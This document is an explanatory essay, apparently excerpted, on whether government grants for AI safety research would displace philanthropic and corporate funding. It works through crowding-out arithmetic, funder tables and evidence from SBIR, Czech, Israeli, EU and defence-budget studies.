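# Would public research grants crowd out philanthropic and corporate funding of AI safety?

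## Who pays for AI safety research and what crowding out means

Crowding out is a fall in private spending caused by public spending on the same thing. When a government starts to pay for a soup kitchen, a physics department or a drug trial, the people and firms who paid before may decide they can stop. Crowding out is full if private spending falls by as much as the government spends, leaving the total unchanged, and partial if it falls by less. Public spending can also increase private spending, which economists call crowding in, for instance when a grant convinces donors that a project is sound.

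AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend and to detect when they do not. A few philanthropies and the companies that build the most capable models pay for most of it. Governments have recently begun to fund it too. If they spend more, the existing funders may spend less, which is called crowding out. No known study has measured whether this happens in AI safety. Economists have studied crowding out in other fields, such as medical research, charity, and corporate research and development (R&D), but their findings apply to AI safety only to the extent that the funders and recipients are similar.

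### Following one foundation's money

A foundation might fund a university laboratory that studies how to tell when an AI model is deceiving its users. If the laboratory then wins a public grant of $1 million, the foundation has to decide how much to give it next.

A government might grant $1 million to a safety laboratory that a foundation also funds. If the foundation does not change its giving, the laboratory has $1 million more than it would have had, and so does AI safety research as a whole. If the foundation decides that the laboratory needs less support and moves $1 million to another safety project, the laboratory ends up where it started. The field still gains $1 million, but the money goes to a project the government did not choose. If the foundation instead moves the $1 million to malaria nets, AI safety gains nothing and the taxpayer has in effect paid for the nets.

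The laboratory's accounts would show the same $1 million loss of private income whether the foundation had moved its money to another safety project or to malaria nets. We therefore need to measure both how much private funding the laboratory lost and how much of that money left AI safety.

Recipient-level crowding out, written *d*, is the private money that the recipient loses because of the grant, as a share of the grant. The retained share, *r*, is the part of that displaced money which its owner still spends on other AI safety work. With a grant of size *G*, the laboratory loses *dG*, other safety projects receive *rdG* of it, and the remainder, *dG* − *rdG*, leaves the field. Dividing by *G* gives field-level crowding out, the private money lost to AI safety as a whole as a share of the grant:

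*d*(1 − *r*)

Suppose that the public grant is $1 million, *d* is 0.7 and *r* is 0.8. The laboratory loses $700,000 of private money. The foundation spends $560,000 of that on other safety projects and takes the remaining $140,000 out of the field. Field-level crowding out is 0.7 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.14, and the grant adds $860,000 to spending on AI safety. This amount is the grant's additionality, meaning the spending (or research) that exists only because of the grant.

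| What the foundation does | *d* | *r* | Laboratory's budget | Other safety projects | AI safety as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps giving as before | 0 | none displaced | +$1,000,000 | 0 | +$1,000,000 |
| Moves $1 million to another safety project | 1 | 1 | 0 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |
| Moves $1 million to malaria nets | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Withdraws $700,000, keeps most of it in the field | 0.7 | 0.8 | +$300,000 | +$560,000 | +$860,000 |
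| Withdraws $700,000, keeps little of it in the field | 0.7 | 0.2 | +$300,000 | +$140,000 | +$440,000 |

The laboratory's accounts are identical in the last two rows, but the field loses four times as much private money in one as in the other. So a finding of heavy crowding out among grant recipients does not, on its own, show that the public money was wasted.

"Loses" here means a loss relative to what the foundation would have given without the public grant, which may differ from what it gave last year. If a foundation with a fast-growing budget raises its gift to the laboratory from $1 million to $1.2 million but would otherwise have given $1.9 million, that is a loss of $700,000. The retained share also measures only dollars, not the value of the research they fund. If the foundation had already picked the best project it could find, its second choice is probably somewhat worse, so the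 field gets a little less research than the retained share implies.

With crowding in, *d* is negative. If a foundation responds to the grant by adding $200,000 of its own, *d* is −0.2. No money is displaced, so *r* does not apply, but the source of the extra $200,000 still matters. If the foundation took it from another safety project, the laboratory gains $200,000 without any increase in the field's total funding from the foundation.

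The same arithmetic applies to frontier companies (those that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google). If public money lets such a company stop paying for a piece of safety research, the company might spend the savings on another safety team, which would count towards *r*, or on training its next model, which would not.

### What counts as AI safety research

The value of *r* depends on how broadly the field is defined. If a foundation stops funding a laboratory that studies deceptive models and funds pandemic preparedness instead, it has moved money out of AI safety but kept it within "catastrophic risk".

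Grant programmes' definitions give workable boundaries for AI safety research. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the page of an international grant fund, defines alignment as developing AI systems that operate according to human goals, without unintended or harmful behaviour. DARPA (2026), the American military's research agency, lists three areas for AI Forge, a programme it runs with the National Science Foundation (NSF). Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model, so that people can spot a failure early and trace its cause. Control means keeping authority over AI agents as their tasks and abilities change. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to withstand deliberate attack. GovSignals, which hosts the programme's application portal, adds assurance for the second cycle. Assurance means finding good grounds to trust a system for a given job,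 including when its results go beyond what human experts can check.

AI safety research here means technical work of these kinds, together with tests of what dangerous things a model can do. It does not include using AI to guard against other dangers, which rules out a good deal of the money that governments announce as AI security funding. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), for example, the British government promises £165 million for a biosecurity initiative that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £60 million for a cyber-defence scheme. These programmes may be worthwhile, but they are not research on making AI systems safe.

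Policy research, campaigning, training courses and grants for people changing careers are harder to classify. They support the field, and safety philanthropies fund many of them, but a public grant for laboratory work does not cover them. The available figures on philanthropic giving rarely list them separately.

### What the philanthropies give

The figures below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the grantmaking platform Manifund, last updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund warns that its numbers are often best guesses from public information.

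| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | What to know about the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409m | $1bn | The 2026 sum covers all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | An estimate; the Foundation has published no list of these grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Mostly advice on other people's giving; the 2026 sum is an aim from a page since taken down |
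| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | An upper limit that also covers other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100m | A plan; pools the money of more than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m | Includes policy work and some causes outside AI |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | First round only; shares donors with SFF |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | The 2025 sum is an estimate |
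| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | The 2026 sum is an estimate |
| Four smaller funders | about $7m | about $33m | BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund |

The 2025 column totals roughly $566 million, and Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of it. The retained share of most philanthropic money therefore depends on how one organisation would respond to public grants.

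The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, but that total covers more than AI safety research. More than half of it is Coefficient's $1 billion, which also has to cover biosecurity and other catastrophic risks. A better guide to Coefficient's scale in this field is the $351 million it says it committed in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, though fieldbuilding includes training programmes and events as well as research. Coefficient's public grants database is an imperfect check. Manifund found that it omits a $160 million grant Coefficient announced in July 2026, and that the 2025 total for one of Coefficient's two funds fell by $12 million within two weeks, apparently because staff had redated or reclassified grants.

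The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an even less certain figure. In June 2026 the Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. The Foundation also fits awkwardly among philanthropies because it owns a large stake in OpenAI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which directs money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is one of the few funders whose grants someone has tried to sort by subject. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) puts the round's expected payout at $34.92 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes about $29.4 million of a slightly lower total to AI, with a range of $28.2 million to $30.6 million depending on how one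 treats the mixed cases. The AI figure is not for research alone, because Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits for AI development, liability laws and labelling rules.

Some dollars also appear in more than one row. Dustin Moskovitz is one of Coefficient's two main donors, supplies $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and helps fund Lightcone Commons, where Tallinn's money appears again. Manifund judges that such overlaps do not change the big picture. That is probably right for the totals, but the overlaps matter more for crowding out, because three funders that draw on one person's fortune are unlikely to respond to a public grant as three independent donors would.

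On these figures, philanthropic giving is rising very fast. If public grants displaced, say, $50 million of private money in 2026, the private total would still rise steeply. Rising private totals are therefore poor evidence that public grants aren't crowding out private money.

### What governments and companies pay

Most public money for AI safety with published figures goes to government institutes rather than outside researchers. The British science ministry plans to give the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the next four years, to maintain its current operations (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026, HM Treasury announced a further £120 million for the institute's testing and research, but did not say how many years this would cover or how much might go to outside laboratories. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) converts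 the £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million.

The American counterpart is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its allocation at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which agrees with the conversion above. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* had called the British funding almost six times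 as large, which is closer to the ratio one gets by comparing pounds with dollars without converting them.

External grants are a closer match to the example of the laboratory with the $1 million grant than a government institute that pays its own staff to test models. A foundation might still lose interest in paying for model tests once a government runs them, but no grantee would switch from one funder to another. The sums available as external grants are modest. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million British programme with grants of up to £200,000 per project. The larger Alignment Project started in July 2025 with over £15 million and had reached £27 million by the time the UK AI Security Institute announced the first 60 awards.

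Only part of that £27 million is public. The fund's backers include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, as well as Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropies. OpenAI says it contributed about £5.6 million, which leaves roughly £21 million from the other backers. The fund publishes no breakdown, so the government share of that £21 million is unknown.

The main external programme in the United States is AI Forge. NSF's *AI Forge* describes university-led research under a forum of government, industry and academic members, but gives no total budget. Manifund puts second-cycle awards at about $1.5 million over one year. The European Union funds research mainly through Horizon Europe, which covers all fields of science, so the programme's total budget does not show how much is spent on AI safety.

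Companies announce their donations to AI safety research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million that leading AI developers and philanthropic partners set up in late 2023. The chip maker Nvidia has promised computing time, which it values at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The stated value of a gift in kind can exceed what the company gives up, for example when it values access to its own products at list price.

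The totals above exclude what frontier companies spend on their own safety teams, because Manifund's digest covers only grants. The wages and computing bills of those teams could well exceed most of the amounts in the table of philanthropies. Even a published figure would be hard to interpret. Work that stops a model from ignoring its instructions is safety research, but it also improves the product, so a company has a lot of freedom in how much of it to label as safety.

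| Source | Sum | External grants or own running costs? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year; a further £120m over an unstated period | Mainly its own testing and research |
| UK Challenge Fund | £5m in total | External grants |
| Alignment Project | over £27m in total | External grants; public, company and philanthropic money mixed |
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | $10m a year | Its own testing and research |
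| AI Forge (US) | about $1.5m per award; no total from NSF | External grants to universities |
| Frontier companies, outside giving | £5.6m from OpenAI to the Alignment Project; part of a $10m fund | External grants |
| Frontier companies, own safety teams | not in these tallies | Internal spending |

The two British grant funds total about £32 million ($43 million), spread over several years, and some of that money is private. Philanthropies gave more than ten times that amount in 2025 alone. Even if each pound of public money displaced a pound of private money, and none of the displaced money stayed in the field, these funds could so far have removed only a small part of private giving. Crowding out matters more for any programmes governments create in future.

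### Why good laboratories spoil a simple comparison

Comparing the private funding of laboratories with and without public grants leads to the wrong answer about crowding out, because the qualities that attract government reviewers also attract foundations.

Suppose a strong laboratory would raise $3.5 million from foundations in a normal year and a weak one $500,000. The strong laboratory wins a $1 million public grant, and its foundations cut their gifts by $500,000 in response, so *d* is 0.5. Someone who later compares the two laboratories would find $3 million of private money at the one with the grant and $500,000 at the one without, which looks like crowding in. Economists call this the selection problem, because the process that awards grants also selects laboratories that would have done well anyway.

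The opposite error is also possible. If a government deliberately funds work that nobody else will fund, that work will receive public grants but very little private money, and a naive analyst will wrongly conclude that the grants crowded out private funding.

Comparing the same laboratory before and after its grant accounts for fixed differences between laboratories, but not for changes over time. A promising result may attract a public grant and a foundation's gift at the same time, and a safety scare can increase both kinds of funding across the whole field. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Britain's extra £120 million came after security incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models had raised concern, and the same incidents probably influenced private donors too.

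The selection problem also affects official claims. DSIT states that each pound of public R&D leverages, on average, £2 of private R&D. This ratio is evidence about crowding out only if the estimate accounts for selection, and it is an average across all British R&D.

### Two ways round the problem

One way is regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and just below the cut-off for a grant. Suppose reviewers score proposals out of 100 and the agency gives $1 million of public money to every laboratory that scores 70 or more. The difference between a score of 70 and one of 69 is mostly chance, so laboratories with those scores should be similar apart from the grant, whereas laboratories that scored 95 and 40 differ in many ways. If the laboratories just above the cut-off go on to raise $300,000 less from private sources than those just below it, the estimate of *d* is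 0.3.

This works only if the agency keeps to its cut-off, nobody inflates the scores of favoured proposals, and many applicants score close to the cut-off. The Alignment Project's first round had 60 winners, of whom perhaps a handful scored that close, so a study of that round could detect only a very large effect. The result would also describe marginal applicants rather than the strongest ones, but marginal applicants are the ones a government would reach by enlarging the programme.

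A small field with few funders poses a worse problem. Suppose the foundation takes $700,000 from the laboratory that won and gives all of it to the one that narrowly lost. The gap in private money between the two is now $1.4 million, so the comparison gives a *d* of 1.4 when the true figure is 0.7. Yet the field has lost nothing, since *r* is 1. The method works only if the winners' grants don't affect the losers, and a donor who moves money from winners to losers violates that condition.

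The other approach uses an instrumental variable, an outside cause of changes in public funding that is unrelated to the recipients' merits. Suppose a legislature settles a budget dispute by raising the research allocation of some regions and not others. As a result, laboratories in the favoured regions each receive $500,000 more public money, and their private income falls by $100,000 compared with laboratories elsewhere. Dividing the change in private money by the change in public money gives −0.2, so *d* is 0.2. Because the budget dispute did not single out good laboratories, their quality cannot explain the result.

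This method works only if the outside cause affects private giving solely through the public grants. Often nobody can prove this, so readers have to judge whether it is plausible. Britain's £120 million would make a poor instrument because the incidents that came before it could have changed private giving directly.

When economists apply either method to grant recipients' accounts, they estimate *d*. To estimate *r*, they would have to track the donor's other donations and work out which ones the donor would not otherwise have made. Data for such a study of AI safety are starting to become available. Manifund's Trace database, which opened in August 2026, already lists more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders.

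## Grants to companies for research they might have funded themselves

A company that wins a research grant is both the recipient and the private funder, so *d* is the fall in the company's own research budget as a share of the grant. That fall depends on which projects the company would have paid for without the grant.

### Which projects a company pays for

Suppose a company could run five research projects, each costing $10 million, and expects them to return 20, 15, 12, 9 and 6 percent a year. Its cost of capital, the return its lenders and shareholders demand, is 10 percent. It therefore funds only the three projects it expects to return more than that, spending $30 million.

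A government agency now offers $10 million for the 20 percent project. If the company has ample cash, it would have run that project anyway. The grant changes neither the 9 percent project's return nor the cost of capital, so the company still has no reason to start that project. It spends $20 million of its own money instead of $30 million and gives the difference to its shareholders. The amount of research stays the same, so *d* is 1.

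Suppose instead that the company can raise only $20 million, perhaps because investors cannot judge its technology. Economists call such a company financially constrained. It runs the 20 and 15 percent projects but not the 12 percent project, even though that would be profitable. A grant for the 20 percent project frees $10 million, which the company spends on the 12 percent project. Here *d* is 0, even though the agency paid for a project the company would have funded anyway.

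A grant for the 9 percent project adds that project at either company, since neither would have paid for it.

| Grant of $10 million | Company with ample cash | Company that can raise only $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | Runs the 20, 15 and 12 percent projects with $30m of its own | Runs the 20 and 15 percent projects with $20m of its own |
| For the 20 percent project | Runs the same three projects with $20m of its own; *d* = 1 | Adds the 12 percent project and still spends $20m of its own; *d* = 0 |
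| For the 9 percent project | Adds the 9 percent project and still spends $30m of its own; *d* = 0 | Adds the 9 percent project and still spends $20m of its own; *d* = 0 |

Many agencies pay only part of a project's cost. *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?* (Lach, 2000) shows that the effect of such a grant on a company's own research spending depends on whether the company would have run the project without it. If the company would have dropped the project, its spending rises by its share of the cost. If it would have run the project anyway, its spending falls by the amount of the grant. On a $10 million project with costs split equally, a $5 million grant adds $5 million of private spending in the first case and removes $5 million in the second.

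A small grant can lead a company to fund a large project it would otherwise reject. The 9 percent project earns $900,000 a year. If the agency pays $1 million of the cost, the company earns that $900,000 on $9 million of its own money, which is exactly 10 percent. A grant slightly above $1 million therefore brings in almost $9 million of private research spending from a company with ample cash, though a company short of cash may have to stop another project to pay its share. The 6 percent project would need a grant of just over $4 million.

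An agency that wanted the most research for its money would look for the 9 percent project, but it cannot see the company's list. Officials also have reasons to pick the 20 percent project. An article in Regulation, the Cato Institute's magazine, points out that an agency which funds the most commercially promising proposals will support work that firms are inclined to finance themselves. Lach adds that officials want to avoid appearing to waste public money, so they may favour projects likely to succeed. Large companies can exploit this because they run many projects in parallel, as Bajgar and Srholec (2023) note in *Are Subsidies to Business R&D Effective?*, and so can more easily find one that will win a competition and that they would have run anyway.

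### The American small-business programme

The model predicts heavy displacement at companies with plenty of cash and little at companies without it. This helps explain why two well-known studies of the American Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) reached seemingly contradictory results. Under SBIR, 11 federal agencies must spend part of their outside research budgets on companies with fewer than 500 employees. The programme paid out about $2.5 billion in 2017.

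Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, estimated several equations together to separate the effect of a grant from the tendency of research-heavy companies to win one. Companies with more employees and more research did win more grants. Wallsten found that the grants had no effect on employment and crowded out the companies' own research spending dollar for dollar (*d* = 1).

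According to Lach, the companies whose research spending fell were young, technology-intensive and publicly traded. Such companies can raise money by selling shares, so they probably resemble the company with ample cash more than the typical small applicant does. Wallsten's result may therefore hold for his companies but not for start-ups that no investor has yet backed. Estimates from equations of this kind also depend on assumptions about what determines the awards, and outsiders find those assumptions harder to check than a cut-off.

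*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used regression discontinuity to compare applicants on either side of the Department of Energy's cut-off for SBIR grants. Phase 1 grants paid up to $150,000 for about nine months of work to prove a concept. Only Phase 1 winners could apply for Phase 2 grants, which paid up to $1 million over two years.

The department's procedure suited this method well. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (Howell, 2019) describes small competitions on narrow topics, such as solar-powered desalination, with about 11 applicants and fewer than two winners on average. A separate office decided how many applicants would win. Programme officials ranked the applicants without knowing that number, so an official who wanted to help a favourite could not be sure how high to rank it.

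A Phase 1 award roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. It also raised patenting and revenue, and the effects were stronger for companies that were short of funding. Howell attributes the effect to the prototypes that the money paid for, which investors could assess even if they could not judge the idea on paper. She doubts that the award worked by certifying a company's quality to investors.

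Phase 2 had almost no measurable effect beyond a small gain in patents. Each competition had too few applicants to compare those on either side of the award cutoff, so Howell used a weaker method and compared winners with losers directly. If the losers were weaker companies, this would make the grants look more effective than they were, but she still found no significant effect on jobs, pay or revenue.

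The weak result for Phase 2 grants may reflect which companies applied more than what $1 million does for a company, so it does not show that large grants displace private money while small ones attract it. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that almost 40 percent of Phase 1 winners did not apply for Phase 2. A disproportionate number of those had already raised venture capital. The Phase 2 rules discouraged them, since a company could not change its business strategy or be more than half owned by investors.

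Another difference is that Wallsten measured what companies spent on research from their own funds, whereas Howell measured venture capital, patents and growth. A start-up that raises $5 million in venture capital may spend it on salespeople rather than research. Its investors might also have backed the runner-up if that company had won the grant instead, in which case the grant moved private money from one company to another without increasing the total. Phase 1 doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital, which is good evidence that it did not deter investors, but we can't calculate *d* from that result.

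The two studies agree about larger companies that win many SBIR awards. Howell's evidence also suggests that the awards crowd out private investment among these companies. Most companies in the Department of Energy's records applied only once, but seven had each applied more than 50 times. The effect of an award on a company's patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them, fell by about 20 percent for each award the company had already won. A company that relies on regular grants presumably no longer needs one to build its first prototype.

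### Measuring research spending on both sides of a cut-off

Bajgar and Srholec (2025) ran a better test in *Crowding in or crowding out?* by combining Howell's method with Wallsten's outcome. They studied ALFA, a Czech programme that paid for applied research in companies between 2011 and 2018. They linked the agency's scores to the national survey of business research, which reports each company's private and public research money separately.

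Expert reviewers scored each proposal from 0 to 100, and the agency funded the highest-scoring proposals until the money ran out. The cut-off rose from 71 points in the first round to 85 in the fourth as competition grew. In their 2023 version, Bajgar and Srholec compared companies whose proposals scored within five points of the cut-off. They dropped one round because the number of proposals jumped at the cut-off, which can mean that someone adjusted the scores. In the other rounds, they found no sign that winners and losers had differed before the awards by more than chance would produce.

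Small and medium-sized companies (up to 250 employees) spent about 2.3 crowns more on research for each crown of subsidy. One of those crowns is the subsidy itself. If the other 1.3 all came from private sources, *d* is −1.3, which is strong crowding in. The extra spending lasted after the projects ended. According to the paper, later subsidies from the same agency may explain this, so part of the lasting gain may be public money.

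Large companies did not increase their research. They received more public money and spent less of their own while the project ran, and the difference largely disappeared afterwards. They also shifted spending from running costs towards equipment. Bajgar and Srholec conclude that the subsidies crowded out private research in large companies, and that financing constraints were an important reason large and small companies responded differently.

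The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. In the 2023 version, total research spending in the smaller companies rose by about 62 percent (0.48 in logarithms), but the margin of error runs from roughly 16 to 125 percent. The average subsidy to such a company was about 1 million crowns a year. At a company with the median research budget of 12.4 million crowns, a 62 percent rise would mean several million crowns of extra research a year, so the ratio of extra research to subsidy would be well above the published 2.3.

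The estimate for large companies raises a similar doubt. Their private research spending fell by about 28 percent on the same scale. At the median subsidised company, with a research budget of 26.7 million crowns, that could be a cut of more than 7 million crowns a year, while the average subsidy was 3.7 million crowns over the whole project. A company would have little reason to cut that much because of so small a grant. According to the paper, a subsidy of this size is also hard to trace in a large company's accounts. The data support some displacement in large companies but are not reliable enough to calculate *d*.

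Although research spending rose, Bajgar and Srholec found no gain in patents, employment or long-term productivity, only a short-term rise in sales among the smaller companies. The subsidies were probably too small for such effects to show up, and research often benefits other companies, which the study did not track. Still, funders can't take a rise in research spending as proof that their grants produced results.

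### Israel and the European Union

Lach studied grants from Israel's Ministry of Industry and Trade between 1990 and 1995. The ministry usually paid half the cost of a project and the company paid the rest. It approved about 70 percent of applications and did not rank them, so Lach could not compare companies just above and below a cut-off. Instead, he compared changes over time in companies with and without subsidies, after allowing for lasting differences between them.

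In a 2000 working paper, Lach estimated that subsidies crowd in private research spending, with an elasticity of 0.22. This means that a subsidy 10 percent larger led a company to spend 2.2 percent more of its own money on research in the long run. The average company received 54 cents of subsidy for each dollar of its own research spending, so the elasticity implies 41 cents of extra private research per dollar of subsidy (0.22 divided by 0.54). Large companies received only 38 cents, so the same elasticity implies a larger increase for them, 58 cents.

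Two years later, Lach's published article of the same title (2002) reported the opposite pattern by company size. Lach estimated that a subsidy of one shekel led small companies to spend 11 more shekels of their own, while the effect on large companies was negative and statistically insignificant. Because large companies received most of the money, the average effect was a gain of 0.23 shekels, which Lach could not distinguish from zero.

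The published version fits the Czech results, but the reversal is a reason not to rely on it heavily. In Lach's data, only 2 to 11 companies a year started receiving a subsidy after a year without one. The figure of 11 shekels is also hard to explain. Equal matching accounts for one shekel, and the other ten would have to come from further projects that the subsidy led to, for instance by paying for a laboratory that several projects could share.

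The average is easier to interpret. If the subsidy covers half of each project's cost and nothing else in the company changes, each shekel of subsidy adds one shekel of private spending when the company would not otherwise have done the project, and removes one when it would have. If *p* is the share of the subsidy that goes to projects companies would have done anyway, the net gain in private spending per shekel is 1 − 2*p*. An average of 0.23 implies that *p* is about 38 percent, and the earlier 0.41 implies about 30 percent. Since the published average could be zero, *p* could as easily be half. On this reading, the ministry paid for much research that companies would have done anyway, but private spending still did not fall on average.

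The European Union's SME Instrument provides better data on small companies than Israel's programme does, but none on large companies, which it excluded. It gave grants of €0.5 million to €2.5 million, which usually covered 70 percent of a project's cost. In *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants*, Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2022) analysed 14,904 applications and 719 awards from 2014 to 2017. They compared winners with losers near the point where each competition's budget ran out.

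The winners invested more, especially in intangible assets, and produced 15 to 31 percent more patents, weighted by later citations. Their chance of raising private equity more than doubled. The effects were larger in younger and smaller companies and in industries that depend heavily on outside finance. This matches what Howell found, but across a much wider range of industries and countries. The average grant was €1.6 million, larger than Howell's Phase 2 awards, so large grants can work when suitable companies apply for them. In an earlier version of the study, early grants of €50,000 from the same European programme had no effect on company performance.

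Santoleri and colleagues also tested whether companies benefit from the money or from the prestige of winning. Proposals that passed the quality threshold but went unfunded because of the limited budget received a certificate, the Seal of Excellence, to help them find other funding. Companies with the certificate did no better than other unsuccessful applicants, so at least in this programme, private investors responded to what companies did with the money.

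The European study, like Howell's, had no figures for research spending by source. A winner may invest more only because it is spending the grant, and it could be spending less of its own money. The Czech study is therefore the only one of these that uses a cut-off and measures private research spending directly.

Ugur and Trushin followed 43,650 British companies that did research between 1998 and 2012 and also found a positive effect of subsidies among start-ups, younger companies and smaller ones. The effect was smaller or negative in recessions. Pless (2020), in *Are "Complementary Policies" Substitutes?*, found that grants and research tax credits reinforce each other in small British companies but act as substitutes in larger ones. A small company that already claims a tax credit may therefore respond more strongly to a grant than one that does not.

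### Grants to safety start-ups

This evidence suggests that a government that wants companies to do more AI safety research would do better to fund small, young ones than large, established ones. None of these studies covered AI safety, and the Czech companies were especially unlike AI start-ups. The median recipient of a Czech ALFA grant was 19 years old, compared with 5 in the American and European programmes. The reasons for the pattern apply to AI safety better than the estimates do. Investors often cannot judge an untested method for inspecting an AI model, and a new company has few assets to offer a lender.

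However, size matters here only because small companies usually lack cash. A safety start-up with 15 employees that has just raised $50 million would respond to a grant in the same way as the company with ample cash. Philanthropic funding is also growing fast, so some safety start-ups may have foundations ready to pay for their best projects. A government should consider an applicant's bank balance and recent fundraising before its number of employees. Frontier companies, unlike the start-ups in these studies, have many projects running and access to enormous sums.

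How a start-up spends the money a grant frees up matters even more. Suppose a start-up plans to spend $1 million on a method for detecting deceptive AI agents and $1 million on its main product. It wins a $1 million grant for the detection method and spends the $1 million it saved on a coding assistant. Its total research spending has risen by the amount of the grant, so a study like the Czech one would find no crowding out. Yet the company does no more safety research than before, because the grant has fully replaced its own safety funding.

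Venture capital carries the same risk. Howell argues that good programmes let companies change direction as they learn, which makes sense if the aim is economic growth. If a start-up drops interpretability for advertising software with its investors' approval, an innovation agency can count that as a success, but a safety funder has lost the research it was paying for and any private money the grant attracted to it.

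In the model, the safest work to fund is work that brings the company little profit, whether or not the company is short of cash. A start-up that sells monitoring software has good reason to improve it, but much less reason to publish a test that its competitors can use for free or to spend six months checking whether someone else's safety method works. The last two correspond to the 9 and 6 percent projects, and a grant for either would add safety research even at a well-funded start-up. An agency that ranks proposals only by commercial promise will tend to miss such projects.

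Howell's results on repeat winners would also soon become relevant. A programme for all of energy technology can find new applicants every year, but AI safety probably has too few start-ups for that. After several rounds, the agency would be choosing mostly among companies it had already funded, and its awards might then have less effect.

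## What industry-wide studies and pooled results show

Comparing grant winners with losers can be misleading for companies, as it can for laboratories. Companies in the same industry hire from the same pool of engineers, learn from each other's patents and compete for the same customers, so a grant to one can easily change what the others spend.

Suppose an agency gives company A $10 million, and A adds $2 million of its own to its research budget. Its rival B decides it can no longer catch up and cuts its research by $5 million. Someone who compares the two companies would conclude that the grant added $7 million of private research, although private research across the industry fell by $3 million. If B instead tries to keep up and adds $5 million, the same comparison would suggest that the grant reduced private research by $3 million, although the industry total rose by $7 million.

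Industry-level studies avoid this mistake by using the total spending of all companies in an industry. This measures field-level crowding out better than *d* does because it includes the reactions of companies that received nothing. But researchers have fewer observations and must work out why the government put more money into one industry than another. Country-level studies also capture money and engineers that move between industries, but there is only one total per country each year, and in a boom both governments and companies tend to spend more.

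Country-level studies can also miss slow responses. The UK government's own time-series analysis could examine only the immediate response to public R&D, because the data were too limited to trace later effects. That response may be misleading. *Public R&D, private R&D and growth* (Huang, Lai and Peretto, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which public and private research can move in opposite directions at first but in the same direction in the long run. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied longer-term effects by classifying the significant postwar changes in the research budgets of five American agencies. They found that larger non-defence budgets led to more innovation and higher business productivity in the long run. These outcomes matter more than spending, but they don't show how much private funders paid.

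### Defence budgets as an outside cause

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, measured private research spending directly, for whole industries and for single companies. Their industry data cover 26 industries in 26 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, from 1987 to 2009. The main comparison covers only research carried out by companies, not by universities or government laboratories. It counts this research as private if companies pay for it and as public if the government does. The company data come from a yearly survey by the French research ministry, which recorded subsidies to about 12,500 companies with usable data between 1980 and 2015.

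Moretti and colleagues dealt with the selection problem by building an instrumental variable from defence budgets, which respond mostly to wars, terrorism and changes of government. After the attacks of 11 September, American spending on defence research rose from 0.45 percent of national income in 2001 to 0.59 percent in 2008, while Germany kept shrinking its military.

A change in the defence budget affects some industries far more than others. If aerospace usually receives 40 percent of defence research money and textiles 1 percent, a $1 billion increase should bring aerospace $400 million and textiles $10 million, whatever their commercial prospects that year. Moretti and colleagues used these predicted sums instead of actual spending because a government might steer defence contracts towards a company it wants to help. Few countries publish defence research spending by industry, so for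 each country they combined American and French industry shares, giving more weight to the one whose patents were more similar to that country's.

The most obvious objection is that war also brings orders for weapons, and an aircraft maker that expects to sell more fighters may spend more on research even without government research money. Moretti and colleagues tested this by looking at military spending on purchases and wages that involved no research. They found no link between that spending and private research, though they could not rule out the objection completely. Another weakness is that much of the variation in their instrument is between countries and years, not between industries. When they tried to remove everything that changed nationally in a given year, too little variation remained for the method to work. Some other national policy that rose and fell with defence budgets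 could therefore have influenced the result. They checked several such factors, including business taxes, research tax credits and the party in power, and the estimate barely changed.

In the OECD data, a 10 percent increase in government funding led companies in the same industry to spend 5 to 6 percent more of their own money the following year. The preferred elasticity is 0.518, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.92. Van Reenen, Steinwender and Moretti (2023) report the same 5 to 6 percent in the journal version.

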